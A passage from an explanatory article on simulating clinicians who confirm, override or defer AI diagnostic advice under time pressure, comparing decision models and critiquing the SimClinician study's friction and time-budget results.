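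The formula's main weakness is that it handles changes to the options badly. If the hospital removes the "defer" button, the formula divides the deferred cases between the other two actions in proportion to how often she already chose each, so at λ = 0.1 she confirms 41% and overrides 59%. A real clinician who defers because she distrusts the advice would probably override most of those cases. Adding a button can also distort the results. If the hospital splits deferring into "ask a colleague" and "decide later", each with the same U and t as before, total deferral rises from 44% to 61%, even though she can do nothing she couldn't do before. This is a serious fault because hospitals would use a simulation to try out new buttons. Modellers can reduce it by grouping similar actions and letting her choose a group first.

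The times are also inputs. The policy gives every override the same two minutes, whether the case is obvious or baffling.

### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

Evidence accumulation models predict how long a decision takes as well as its outcome. The best-known, the diffusion decision model, represents a choice between two answers as a running total of noisy evidence. Suppose a pathologist is reviewing a slide that the AI has misread. Her total starts at x, somewhere between 0 and a. If it falls to 0, she confirms the AI's answer, and if it reaches a, she overrides it. What she sees in the tissue raises the total at an average rate v, called the drift, while noise makes it fluctuate. The distance between the thresholds, a, is larger for a cautious person, who needs more evidence before deciding.

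Without advice she would start halfway. Advice moves her start towards confirming, and time pressure lowers a. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the chance that she reaches the correct override is

P = (1 − e^(−2vx)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

Suppose the simulated clinician has a drift rate of v = 1 and starts 30% of the way up from the "follow" boundary to the "reject" boundary. Reducing the distance between the boundaries from a = 2 to a = 1 raises the share of cases in which she follows wrong advice from 29% to 48%. Her average decision time falls from 0.82 to 0.22 units. This time is (a·P − x)/v, where P is the probability that she rejects the advice and x is her starting point.

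Most of that rise has little to do with the AI. If she started halfway, with no advice, her error rate on the same slides would rise from 12% to 27%. She also becomes more likely to override correct advice, because noise determines more of her decisions when the threshold is low. If the AI is right on 90% of slides, her overall confirmation rate drops from 89% to 83% under pressure, even though her overreliance increases.

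This result depends on where the starting point goes when the thresholds move closer together. It could stay at 30% of the way up, or it could stay the same distance from the middle (0.4 units at a = 2).

| | Mistakes without advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice overridden | All advice confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 12% | 29% | 4% | 89% |
| a = 1, start still 30% of the way up | 27% | 48% | 13% | 83% |
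| a = 1, start still 0.4 below the middle | 27% | 79% | 3% | 95% |

There is a statistical argument for the fixed distance. If she treats advice as evidence, its worth shouldn't depend on how rushed she is. When both answers are equally likely beforehand and v = 1, advice that is right 69% of the time justifies a shift of 0.4, and advice that is right 90% of the time justifies a shift of 1.1. At a = 2, a shift of 1.1 is more than the distance from the middle to the threshold, so she would confirm without looking at the tissue.

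Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, tested the two ingredients on 19 pathologists and 37 students. They sorted images of single white blood cells into normal cells and blasts, the abnormal cells of acute leukaemia. Participants had five seconds per image in some blocks and one second in others. In a third kind of block, a red dot appeared before half of the images to signal that a blast was likely, and it was right 65% of the time. In both pathologists and students, the one-second limit lowered the threshold, and the dot moved the starting point slightly towards "blast". When the researchers analysed the choices without the response times, they found no clear effect of the limit or the dot on the pathologists.

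This is good evidence that time pressure lowers the threshold in clinicians, at least for decisions that take seconds. The dot was only a crude stand-in for AI advice, since it never signalled a normal cell. The time limit and the dot never occurred in the same block, so the experiment can't show whether a hurried pathologist gives the dot more weight, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

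Trueblood and colleagues also cite a study with a pace closer to that of a real laboratory. When staff who screened cell samples with an automated system spent 3.7 minutes per slide instead of 5, the share of slides they found abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. Either a lower threshold or skipping parts of the slide could explain this.

### Does advice move the start or slow the other answer?

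Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, give reason to doubt that advice moves the starting point. They had 24 laypeople judge whether pairs of aircraft on a simulated radar screen would come too close. Each person made 2,400 decisions, half of them with an automated aid that was right 90% of the time. Participants made mistakes on 11% of trials without the aid, 6% of trials when the aid was right, and 27% of trials when it was wrong.

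Those figures are close to the invented pathologist's 12%, 4% and 29% at a = 2, so a shifted starting point can reproduce these choices quite well. It reproduces the response times less well. In the invented example, right advice makes correct answers about a third faster, and wrong advice makes them about a quarter slower. The participants' correct answers were also slower when the aid was wrong, taking 2.48 seconds compared with 2.02 on matched unaided trials. But they were no faster when the aid was right, taking 2.08 seconds compared with 2.03. The time spent reading the advice could hide a small gain, but is unlikely to hide one of a third.

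Strickland and colleagues explain this with a race model. Each answer has its own running total, and the first total to reach its threshold wins. Advice can act on the race in two ways:

rate for the recommended answer = rate without advice + E

rate for the other answer = rate without advice − I

E stands for excitation and I for inhibition. The fitted model showed strong inhibition and only weak excitation. The researchers also tried a version in which the advice changed the thresholds, which is mathematically the same as moving the starting point. They found no support for it.

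If advice only inhibits, a simulated clinician must still gather evidence from the slide before she can confirm, and wrong advice delays her when she may have no time to spare. If E is large, the advice alone can trigger a confirmation. A programmer can therefore set how much her decisions depend on evidence from the slide and how much on the advice alone.

The participants had strong reasons to be careful, because accepting wrong advice cost them nine times as much of their bonus as rejecting right advice, and the aid was about as accurate as they were. *Automated decision aids* (2023) used the same kind of aircraft task and found that people treated an aid that was right 75% of the time mainly as an adviser. When the aid was right 95% of the time, they built up evidence directly from its advice, and those who did this more also trusted the aid more. A clinician who works with a very accurate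 AI system may therefore need a larger E than the 24 participants did.

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, come closer to medicine. In two experiments, 92 laypeople agreed or disagreed with advice on whether an X-ray showed a fracture. They responded 90 and 47 milliseconds more slowly when the advice supposedly came from an AI rather than from people, and the fitted model attributed this to a slightly higher threshold. The researchers also report a much larger built-in preference for agreeing.

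That preference is doubtful, because it appears in the estimates only when the advice was wrong. In the first experiment, the distance to the threshold for wrong AI advice was 2.84 for agreeing and 4.57 for disagreeing, but for right advice the distances were nearly equal, at 3.90 and 3.83. In the second experiment, the distance for right advice was shorter for disagreeing (3.01) than for agreeing (4.37). People who haven't yet looked at the X-ray can't set a threshold according to whether the advice is right. Strickland and colleagues avoided this circularity by keeping the thresholds the same for every type of case. A simulated clinician who used the X-ray estimates would have to know whether the advice was right before she looked at the X-ray.

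Whichever version a programmer chooses, the simulated clinician should usually take longer to override the AI's advice than to confirm it. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on how people rely on AI when more is at stake, found that longer deliberation was associated with rejecting more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong.

A model with only two thresholds can't represent deferring, but a race model can include a third running total for "defer". *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a race model with three answers and fit it to data. It is less clear what evidence should drive the "defer" total. One could let it rise steadily with time, so that the simulated clinician defers if neither of the other totals reaches its threshold first.

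These models also need a lot of data. The aircraft task took two sessions of about 90 minutes per person, and few clinicians would sit through that. The 2026 guide recommends first checking that fitting the model to simulated data recovers the parameters used to generate the data, and warns that parameters can trade off against each other when few trials constrain them. Real logs are harder to fit, since a response time of four minutes may include a phone call. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* (Boag et al., 2025) points out that valid conclusions depend on a close match between the model's assumptions and the task. Trueblood and colleagues found that their model had trouble with long response times even when participants had at most five seconds to respond.

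### A mixture of strategies

A clinician may not lower one threshold but switch between distinct ways of working. A mixture policy gives each strategy k its own probabilities and a weight w_k, so that

P(a) = Σ w_k·P_k(a)

Time pressure changes the weights but not the strategies themselves. In this example, a brief check catches 30% of the AI's errors and a full check catches 60%.

| Strategy | Minutes | Wrong advice followed | Right advice overridden | Weight when quiet | Weight when busy |
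|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at once | 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Check briefly | 1 | 70% | 4% | 30% | 30% |
| Check fully | 2 | 40% | 2% | 50% | 10% |
| *All cases, quiet* | *1.3* | *61%* | *2.2%* | | |
| *All cases, busy* | *0.6* | *85%* | *1.4%* | | |

Under time pressure, the simulated clinician follows wrong advice more often but overrides right advice less often, because she rarely looks. In the diffusion model with a starting point 30% of the way up, both errors increased. A mixture also predicts clusters of response times, here near 0.1, 1 and 2 minutes, which change in size but not position. A falling threshold instead shortens times across the whole distribution.

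The weights can come from applying the time-cost formula to strategies instead of actions. The simulated clinician then decides how closely to examine a slide before she knows what she will find. This is more realistic than having her compare the benefits of confirming and overriding the AI's advice on a slide she hasn't examined.

People can also learn the weights. *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* describes a theory by Gao and Lee in which people estimate how well automatic and manual control work from the performance they see, then choose between them. A clinician who accepts AI advice immediately all day learns little about how well she would do by checking it, so her weights could stay changed after a busy week ends.

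Some evidence supports treating the strategies as separate. In pilot studies for the alien experiment, many laypeople told Swaroop and colleagues that they had either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. Each simulated clinician can have her own weights to represent the stable difference between people who overrely on AI and people who don't.

A brief check also seems to be a real option for experts. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* reports that 16 radiologists classified chest X-rays well above chance after seeing them for a fifth of a second, while 18 medical students did no better than chance. The task involved no AI advice, but it suggests that a radiologist can check an image in a glance that is too short for a student. If so, values for the brief check from students or laypeople will be too pessimistic for experienced staff.

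The main difficulty is telling the strategies apart. *The role of inhibition in modeling decision making with spiking neural networks* compares two strategies, one that weighs all the evidence and one that stops at the best single clue. They predicted different choices on only 47% of the problems in one condition and 36% in another. AI advice makes this harder. When the advice is right, all three strategies in the example confirm it at least 96% of the time, so nearly all the evidence about which one she uses comes from the few cases in which the AI is wrong. A researcher who adds a fourth or fifth strategy can fit almost any record of choices.

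### A queue and a store of attention

The policies so far treat each case as if the clinician had just arrived at work. To simulate a shift, the programmer has to carry something over from one case to the next. Let n be the number of patients waiting and A her attention, from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (fresh). For each alert, the program does the following:

1. It sets the price of time from the queue: λ = λ₀ + c·n.
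2. It picks an action. With probability A she considers the case and chooses by the time-cost formula. Otherwise she takes the quickest action without considering it.
3. It moves the clock forward by the minutes that action takes.
4. It adds the patients who have arrived in that time, r per minute on average, and removes the current patient unless she deferred.
5. It replaces A with (1 − δ)·A, because the alert has used up some attention. If she takes a break, it replaces A with A + ρ(1 − A), which restores a share ρ of what she has lost.

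On the original screen, where confirming is quickest, let λ₀ = 0.1, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, with half a patient arriving per minute. A fresh clinician with five people waiting then has a λ of 0.6, so she confirms 50% of the time, overrides 33% and defers 17%. She works more slowly and defers more when the queue is shorter, which makes it grow, and hurries when it is longer, which makes it shrink. The queue therefore stays around five, and she confirms roughly half of the advice.

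After eighty more alerts without a break, her attention has fallen to 0.45. She now confirms more than half of her cases in half a minute without considering them, and the queue mostly clears. With hardly anyone waiting, she confirms about two thirds of the advice. Anyone who looked only at her log would see that she confirmed more when the queue was short, and might conclude that waiting patients made her more careful, although the program's rule is that they make her less careful.

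Some research on human–AI collaboration already models the user's attention. *When not to help* (2025) models a user who, at each step, either pays attention to the AI and follows it or ignores it and decides alone. The AI can also withhold its advice. The advice is never wrong, so the user can't overrely on it. A medical simulation would have to allow for wrong advice.

The hospital studies of alert fatigue gave only mixed support to the assumption that alerts drain attention, and even less to the queue term. Help with one task may also reduce attention to another. A conference abstract published by MathPsych, a society for mathematical psychology, reports that giving people a decision aid for one task slowed the build-up of evidence for a second, unaided task. A simulated clinician may therefore need less attention for the case with advice but have less left for everything else.

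This kind of policy has the most settings to guess: λ₀, c, r, δ and ρ, in addition to β and all the benefits and times. A hospital can measure r and the times directly, but nobody can observe A, and different pairs of c and δ can produce much the same shift. The formula for λ also counts every patient equally, although one patient with chest pain should raise λ more than five who need repeat prescriptions.

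### A language model told to hurry

A programmer can also ask a language model to play the clinician. The prompt describes the clinician's role, the patient, the AI's advice and the time pressure, for instance that twelve people are waiting. This policy has no formula, so its probabilities are the shares of many runs in which the model confirms, overrides or defers. Unlike the other policies, it can work from a patient's notes without anyone first turning them into benefits and drift rates.

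Telling a model to hurry doesn't give it less time. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) notes that its models, which answered each question with a single token (a word or piece of a word), processed a question for equally long whether the instructions mentioned hurrying or waiting. In the human experiment behind it, people who had to wait 15 seconds before judging whether someone had broken a rule relied more on the rule's wording than people who had to answer within 4 seconds. If a model shifted in the same way, it would be imitating what hurried people tend to say, and it could do so only for effects reflected in its training text.

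Models that reason at length can at least shorten their reasoning. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), urgent wording made nearly all the models write less. Their accuracy hardly changed on two easier question sets, and five of the six models did better on a harder set, whereas a hurried person would normally do worse. A simulated clinician built on these models would have made time pressure look harmless or even helpful, though newer models may respond differently.

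*The PERFORM Study* (Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) gave 60 multiple-choice cases to 24 residents in obstetrics and gynaecology and to eight language models from 2024 or earlier, with a time limit on 20 of the cases. At first glance, the models seem to do worse under the time limit. No one received AI advice, and the models answered without playing a resident.

| | 40 untimed cases | 20 timed cases |
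|---|---|---|
| Residents | 73.2% right | 49.6% right |
| Language models | 76.9% right | 67.5% right |

The models' drop could be due to chance (p = 0.075), and its cause is unclear because the main text doesn't explain how the time constraint was applied to the models. A specialist ran them with standardised prompts, but the article leaves the procedure to a supplement. The constraint could have been a sentence in the prompt, a limit on answer length, or just a label on the question.

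The timed cases also differed from the untimed ones and may have been harder. Martinelli and colleagues correct for difficulty by multiplying the residents' timed score by 1.139, which raises it from 49.6% to 56.5%. That factor is the models' untimed score (76.9) divided by their timed score (67.5), so the correction works only if the models' entire drop came from case difficulty and none of it from the time constraint. Yet they also present the leading models as resilient under time pressure. They describe identical questions that appeared both with and without a time limit, but the eight models gave 480 answers in total, or one per model for each of the 60 cases, so no model answered the same case both ways.

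On the most charitable reading, the models served as a measure of difficulty, and time pressure lowered the residents' scores by about 17 points. This is useful evidence about clinicians if what is hard for a model is equally hard for a resident, but it isn't evidence that a model can stand in for a hurried resident.

Language models do make some of the same errors as people. Across the 60 cases, the errors of the three best models correlated with those of the residents at 0.67, so they tended to find the same cases hard. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared models with psychologists and psychiatrists on disability assessments and found that they shared a reductionist bias and were similarly inconsistent. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), the most common faults were familiar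 to doctors, such as stopping the search after one finding, settling on a diagnosis too early and sticking with a first impression.

But those faults appeared in only 89 of 1,008 evaluations, and the rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst. A simulated clinician's mistakes would then depend more on the choice of model than on the time pressure described in the prompt. Switching to a better model could remove the errors that the simulation is meant to study. Even if a model shares a bias with people, that doesn't show that the model's bias grows when time is short, as it may in people.

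Response times are a further problem because a model's speed depends on the hardware as well as the question. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found that four models took longer over questions they got wrong, which resembles human behaviour, but the times included platform delays. One model's median time was 17 seconds for text questions and 134 seconds for questions with a figure, a roughly eightfold increase that no one would expect from a radiologist.

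*Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) calculates how long a simulated user takes to reply in conversation instead of measuring it. It adds a fixed delay for thinking to a typing time, which is the length of the reply divided by a typing speed of 30 to 60 words per minute. Length is a fair guide to time in written answers. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), the correlation between the length of people's responses and their response time was 0.49 in one set of experiments and 0.40 in another. These correlations leave most of the variation in time unexplained, and the method fails for a clinician who thinks for three minutes and then clicks once.

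A safer design uses the language model only to read the notes and rate how plausible the AI's advice looks, then uses one of the formulas to turn that rating into an action and a time. The programmer can then set the time pressure with a number whose effect is known, rather than with an adjective in a prompt.

### What each policy can predict

A simulation can also combine these policies. For example, a queue can set λ, λ can set the weights of a mixture, and each strategy in the mixture can have its own threshold. But each addition brings more settings to estimate, so it makes sense to start from what the simulation has to predict.

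| Policy | Response times | Deferral | Differences between people | Change over a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice with a time cost | No, they are an input | Yes, as a third action | Only with separate values of β, U or λ for each person | Only if λ changes |
| Evidence accumulation | Yes, including their spread | Only in a race with a third total | Yes, from each person's fitted drift and thresholds | Only if the parameters change |
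| Mixture of strategies | Partly, in clusters around each strategy's usual time | Only if one strategy ends in deferring | Yes, from each person's weights | Only if the weights change |
| Queue and attention | Waiting times, but not the time for one decision | Yes, including the patient's return to the queue | Only with separate settings for each person | Yes |
| Language model | No, the programmer has to assign them | Yes, if the prompt offers it | Doubtful, since a change of persona may not change behaviour realistically | Doubtful, even if the prompt describes the shift so far |

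## What did the SimClinician simulation show, and what was built into it?

Cenacchi and colleagues built SimClinician to try out a dashboard for psychologists before recruiting any, so no clinician took part. The cases come from 276 recorded interviews in a research collection called E-DAIC, which also holds scores from questionnaires about depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). An AI model rates each person's depression from 0 to 4 and PTSD from 0 to 2. A simulated psychologist then confirms the ratings, overrides them upward or downward, or defers. The policy for choosing between these actions is simpler than any described above. It gives each action a weight, then picks one at random in proportion to the weights.

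The SimClinician simulation varied five things. The first was the psychologist's general attitude, which was "safety" (when in doubt, rate the person as more severe), "parsimony" (don't raise the severity without strong evidence) or "deferral" (prefer more information or a second opinion). The other four were whether overriding the AI needed an extra click, whether the time budget was short or long, whether the screen showed risk as a number or as a band, and whether explanations were on or off. This gave 48 conditions (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2), each with 10,000 simulated cases.

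### One decision, step by step

Cenacchi and colleagues print the policy as Algorithm 1. Take a person whose depression the AI rates at d = 2 and whose PTSD it rates at p = 1. The program first combines the two ratings into a risk score:

R = 100(0.6·d/4 + 0.4·p/2)

Here R is 100(0.3 + 0.2), or 50. The dashboard shows the ratings, the score and evidence from the interview, such as the person's tone of voice, words and gaze.

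The policy then compares R with two thresholds to set a weight for confirming. The weight is 0.7 if R reaches the higher threshold, 0.5 if it reaches only the lower one, and 0.2 if it reaches neither. So the simulated psychologist is more inclined to confirm a high risk than a low one, whether or not the AI is right. With invented thresholds of 40 and 60, this person's ratings give a confirmation weight of 0.5.

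The simulation then sets weights for the two leanings. Overriding upward gets a weight of b↑ if d is 2 or 3, or if p is 1. Overriding downward gets a weight of b↓ if d is 0 or 1 and p is 0. Each weight is zero when its condition isn't met. The example meets the condition for the upward leaning, so with an invented b↑ of 0.3, the weights are 0 for overriding downward, 0.5 for confirming and 0.3 for overriding upward.

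The program adds random noise to each weight, raises any weight below 0.000001 to that value, and divides each weight by the total to get probabilities. It then uses these probabilities to draw one action. Without noise, the psychologist has a 62.5% chance (0.5/0.8) of confirming and a 37.5% chance of overriding upward.

The program applies friction last. If it has drawn an override whose probability was below a set value, γ, it changes the override to a confirmation.

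An upward override raises both ratings by one step, and a downward override lowers both by one step, as far as the scales allow. For the person in the example, an upward override would change the ratings from (2, 1) to (3, 2) and raise the risk score from 50 to 85, while a downward override would change them to (1, 0) and lower the score to 15. A psychologist who thought the AI had underrated the depression but got the PTSD right could not record that. Real clinicians do split up advice like this. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians received AI recommendations for treating sepsis and often followed some parts while rejecting or delaying others. Cenacchi and colleagues list that study among earlier work on "synthetic clinicians", but its participants were real.

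### What the runs produced

| Attitude | Confirmed | Other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | about 94% | A few upward overrides |
| Parsimony | about 39% | About 61% downward overrides |
| Deferral | Mixed | Many downward overrides, some deferrals |

Friction raised the overall confirmation rate by 22.9 percentage points. It also cut upward overrides by 2 to 3 points under the safety and deferral attitudes. Upward overrides did not exceed about 8.4% in any condition. The simulated psychologists made 95% of their decisions within about 139 milliseconds.

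Cenacchi and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals, which are narrow because there are so many simulated cases. With 240,000 cases on each side of the friction comparison, the margin on each confirmation rate is about 0.2 points. This margin reflects only how precisely the program's own probabilities were estimated, so more runs would shrink it without adding any information about psychologists. The simulated cases also come from only 276 interviews, each used about 1,700 times.

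### Where the 23 points come from

The friction rule can turn an override into a confirmation but never the reverse, so apart from chance, friction could only raise the confirmation rate or leave it unchanged. The size of the effect depends on γ, an assumed number, and a small change in γ can change it a lot. In the example, the upward override has a probability of 37.5%. If γ is 0.3, the rule cancels none of these overrides and confirmation stays at 62.5%, but if γ is 0.4, the rule cancels all of them and confirmation rises to 100%.

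Across many kinds of case, some overrides fall below γ and others don't, so the average can be anywhere in between. The article doesn't give the values of γ, the thresholds, the leanings or the noise. The 22.9-point result therefore depends on settings that readers can't inspect, and different settings would have changed it.

The rule is also an odd way to model an extra click, because it removes every override the psychologist was unlikely to make and leaves the more likely ones unchanged. A real extra click would presumably make both somewhat rarer, as added time does in the policies described earlier. An override can also be unlikely because the AI is seldom wrong on such cases, and the rule then removes the corrections needed when it is wrong.

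Little of the 22.9-point average rise in confirmations came from the safety attitude. Nearly every decision under that attitude is either a confirmation or an upward override, so when friction cut upward overrides by 2 to 3 points, confirmations can have risen by only about as much. Because the three attitudes have equal numbers of cases, the other two must have gained about 33 points each on average, mostly from downward overrides that became confirmations.

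According to the printed rule, though, the psychologist tends to lower the AI's ratings only when the AI has rated depression at 0 or 1 and PTSD at 0. If the program follows that rule, most of the headline effect comes from preventing psychologists from lowering ratings that are already at or near the bottom of both scales. When the AI rates someone 0 on both scales, a downward override changes nothing, but the program still counts it as an override.

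The mix of ratings also explains much of the contrast between safety and parsimony. Under parsimony, 61% of decisions were downward overrides, so at least about 61% of the AI's ratings must have been in that bottom corner. (Noise could produce downward overrides elsewhere, but it would also produce upward ones, and under parsimony there were almost none.) A safety psychologist has no reason to override upward in that corner, and so confirms most cases by default. If everyone had ratings of 2 and 1, as in the example, the ranking would reverse with no change in either attitude, because a safety psychologist would confirm 62.5% of the time and a parsimony psychologist, with no upward leaning, would confirm every time. Cenacchi and colleagues' conclusion that safety aligns clinicians with the AI therefore depends on the mix of ratings.

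### More confirming of what?

A higher confirmation rate is an improvement only if the advice is right. The printed policy doesn't compare the AI's ratings with the person's questionnaire scores, so for any given pair of ratings it confirms wrong advice as often as right advice. In the example with γ at 0.4, overreliance would rise from 62.5% to 100%, along with the confirmation rate. The outputs of Algorithm 1 include tables of right and wrong ratings before and after the psychologist's decision, which would show whether friction did harm, but the published results don't include these tables.

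The PTSD ratings are a particular concern. Cenacchi and colleagues checked how well the AI's stated probabilities matched the questionnaires. After a statistical correction, the average gap was about 3 percentage points for depression and 17 for PTSD, with a maximum of 68 for PTSD. They report that the AI chronically underestimates PTSD, which they attribute to the small number of people in the interviews who have it.

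That explanation is hard to reconcile with another article by the same researchers. *Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis across Depression and Post-traumatic Stress Disorders* (Cenacchi, Richards and Cao, 2025) describes a model that produces the same two ratings from interviews of this kind. It may be the model behind SimClinician, but the SimClinician article doesn't cite it. In the Tri-Modal data, 140 of 405 people were in the most severe PTSD band and only 85 (21%) were in the lowest. If SimClinician's interviews are similar and its AI had rated PTSD correctly, no more than about 21% of cases could have had a downward leaning, yet 61% received a downward override. Possibly the AI rated PTSD at 0 much too often, and the simulated psychologists then acted on its mistakes.

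Some upward overrides may therefore have been corrections. Cenacchi and colleagues call them unnecessary escalation and count their decline as a gain in safety, because specialist referrals cost money and worry patients. But the simulation doesn't establish that they were unnecessary. When an AI tends to miss PTSD, a click that discourages psychologists from raising its ratings could leave ill people untreated.

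### The time budget is missing from the policy

Cenacchi and colleagues write that the policy captures bounded rationality under time pressure. The policy as printed includes only two of the five factors they varied.

| What the researchers varied | Where it enters the printed policy |
|---|---|
| Attitude | The leanings, and possibly the thresholds |
| Friction | γ |
| Time budget | Nowhere |
| Number or band on the screen | Nowhere |
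| Explanations on or off | Nowhere |

The formulas also leave out the evidence from the interview, although according to the accompanying text it can make the psychologist more likely to override the AI. They use only the two ratings, the risk score and the policy's settings.

If the program matches the printed policy, a simulated psychologist with a short time budget makes the same choices as one with a long budget, apart from chance. Cenacchi and colleagues point out patterns in the confirmation rate related to attitude and friction, but none related to time. The condition they name as having the most upward overrides combines a safety attitude, no friction, a long time budget, a numeric display and explanations. But eight conditions combine a safety attitude with no friction, and one of them would come out highest even if the other three factors had no effect. With 10,000 cases per condition,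 chance alone would typically put the highest about 0.4 percentage points above the average of the eight.

Response times were shorter under the short time budget, so some part of the program must use the budget. But 139 milliseconds is too short for human deliberation. People need roughly 200 milliseconds just to press a key when a light comes on, and the laypeople in the aircraft experiment took about two seconds per decision. A psychologist reviewing an interview would need far longer. The article doesn't explain how the simulated times arise. They may show that the dashboard responds promptly, and Cenacchi and colleagues compare them with the delays that software users find disruptive. However, Cenacchi and colleagues also conclude that friction has a negligible cognitive cost. The simulation couldn't have detected such a cost, because the simulated psychologists had nothing to read and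 didn't have to come up with a reason.

Deferral has a similar problem. The legend to Algorithm 1 lists it as a fourth action, but the line that draws an action has weights only for down, confirm and up, and no setting represents a tendency to defer. The policy as printed therefore can't produce deferrals, but the results include some. Either the program has a step that the article omits or someone assigned the deferrals in another way. The article gives no rule for deferral, so readers can't use it to work out whether hurried clinicians put decisions off.

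If Cenacchi and colleagues added a time term to the simulation, they would have to decide whether a short time budget makes psychologists confirm the AI's advice more or less often, and their article supports both answers. Citing Liang and Xue, they write that physicians under cognitive load are more likely to reject algorithmic advice to protect their autonomy. But Liang and Xue's survey found that time pressure strengthened both the appeal of a useful system and the fear of losing face by using it. Cenacchi and colleagues also write that time pressure increases reliance on quick rules of thumb and amplifies confirmation bias, which could make a hurried psychologist accept advice that fits her first impression. The simulation would reproduce whichever of the two effects the programmer built in.

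### What an extra step did in a real hospital

There is evidence from clinicians that a small extra step can change what they do. Cenacchi and colleagues write that the size of their friction effect agrees with earlier work on such prompts, and cite a study of meropenem, a powerful antibiotic. In that study, *1190. Nudging Away from Alert Fatigue* (Ezran, Mercuro and colleagues, 2023), Maine Medical Center added a summary of meropenem's accepted uses to its ordering screen, and a button that prescribers had to press to attest to their order. The share of orders that prescribers began but didn't sign rose from 20.3% to 32.7%. There was no significant difference at other hospitals in the same group, which didn't change their screens.

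That is a rise of 12.4 points, about half SimClinician's 22.9. With 291 orders before and 147 after, the 95% interval is roughly 4 to 21 points. Part of the effect may come from the summary, because a doctor who reads that meropenem isn't recommended for her patient has a better reason to stop than an inconvenient button. Prescribers also opened only about half as many orders after the change, so the two sets of orders may differ in other ways.

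Before the change, prescribers signed about 80% of the orders they opened, but 90% of patients received the drug within 24 hours of someone opening an order. Some prescribers must therefore have abandoned an order and then ordered the drug after all. After the change, the share of patients who received it fell to 74.8%. Ezran and colleagues conclude that inappropriate prescribing decreased, but they report how often prescribers completed orders and how often patients received the drug, not whether those patients needed it.

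The study supports the general idea that clinicians do less of whatever a screen makes harder. But it can't provide a value for γ, because the prescribers had no AI advice to override and the button made their own plan harder to carry out.

### What SimClinician can be used for

Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They describe their policies as intentionally simple and say they omit factors such as fatigue, anchoring and interruptions. They warn against mistaking gains in a simulation for clinical benefit, and want researchers to label such results "in silico" (produced on a computer) and publish the settings and random seeds. They plan to run a pilot with a small group of clinicians, refit the policy to what those clinicians do, and repeat the analysis before wider use. Hospitals' existing records of overrides could supply more realistic starting values. On this view,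 the 22.9 points are a placeholder for the result the method will give once someone has measured the inputs.

This is a reasonable defence of the method, but Cenacchi and colleagues claim more elsewhere in the article. They call the result on upward overrides "clinically meaningful" and write that the trade-off between friction and speed "clearly favors adoption". A policy that no one has yet compared with a clinician cannot support either statement. The article reports no pilot and does not link to the program's code.

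SimClinician is already useful for tasks that hardly depend on how realistic its simulated psychologist is. The same controller runs the large batches and operates the dashboard in a real web browser, clicking buttons as a user would. This can reveal a button that fails, a screen that loads slowly or a log that records the wrong rating, though a simulated user who clicked at random would also find most of these faults. The dashboard also replays people's expressions and eye movements on an animated face, so researchers can study them without sharing videos of patients.

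A team can also use SimClinician to explore assumptions by varying them. They could run it with every plausible value of γ and report a range for how much friction raises confirmation, from zero to some upper limit, instead of a single figure. This would help them decide which number to measure first. It would also expose weaknesses in the rule itself. For a person rated (2, 1), the rule in the example allows only two rates of upward override once friction is on, 37.5% or zero. If psychologists in a pilot overrode such ratings upward 20% of the time with the extra click and 37.5% without it, no value of γ would fit, and the team would need a different model of friction.

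Cenacchi and colleagues also propose giving the simulation's logs to ethics boards to show how often clinicians can be expected to override the AI, as grounds for believing a live study will be safe. This use deserves more caution because, until someone has fitted the policy to real decisions, the logs reflect the researchers' assumptions. A board could reasonably accept them as proof that the software works, but should ask for other evidence of how psychologists will respond to it.

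## How can a simulated clinician be tested against real decisions?

If a hospital's pathologists override 5.8% of the AI's advice and a simulated pathologist does the same, the match alone doesn't show that they make decisions in the same way. Simulated clinicians who work in quite different ways can produce the same rate. In this invented example, two simulated pathologists each read 1,000 slides, and the AI is wrong on 100 of them.

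The first clinician is in a hurry, so she confirms the advice on half of the slides after a five-second glance. She checks the other half carefully, for a minute each, and on those slides she overrides 80% of wrong advice and 4% of right advice. The second clinician spends 90 seconds on every slide but believes the AI unless the tissue clearly contradicts it, so she overrides 40% of wrong advice and 2% of right advice.

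| | Hurried but careful | Trusting but slow |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Right advice overridden | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Override rate | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Time per slide | 5 or 60 seconds | About 90 seconds |
| Wrong advice followed if she had ample time | 20% | 60% |

The two clinicians have the same override rate and the same rate of overreliance, 60%, and differ only in their response times. But if a hospital hired more staff, the first clinician's overreliance would fall to 20%, while the second's would stay at 60%.

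Average times may not distinguish the two clinicians. If the trusting clinician took 32.5 seconds per slide, both would have the same average, and only the spread of times would show that just one of them has two ways of working.

Clinicians with the same override rate can also differ in how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose the trusting clinician overrides only when the AI reports low confidence, which it does on 22 slides where it is wrong and 36 where it is right. She still overrides 58 slides, but she now follows 78% of the wrong advice. A researcher would need trusted answers for the slides to notice this. Matching one overall rate tests a simulation very little, because almost any policy has a setting that makes overrides more or less common, and a programmer can nearly always adjust it to fit.

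### What to record

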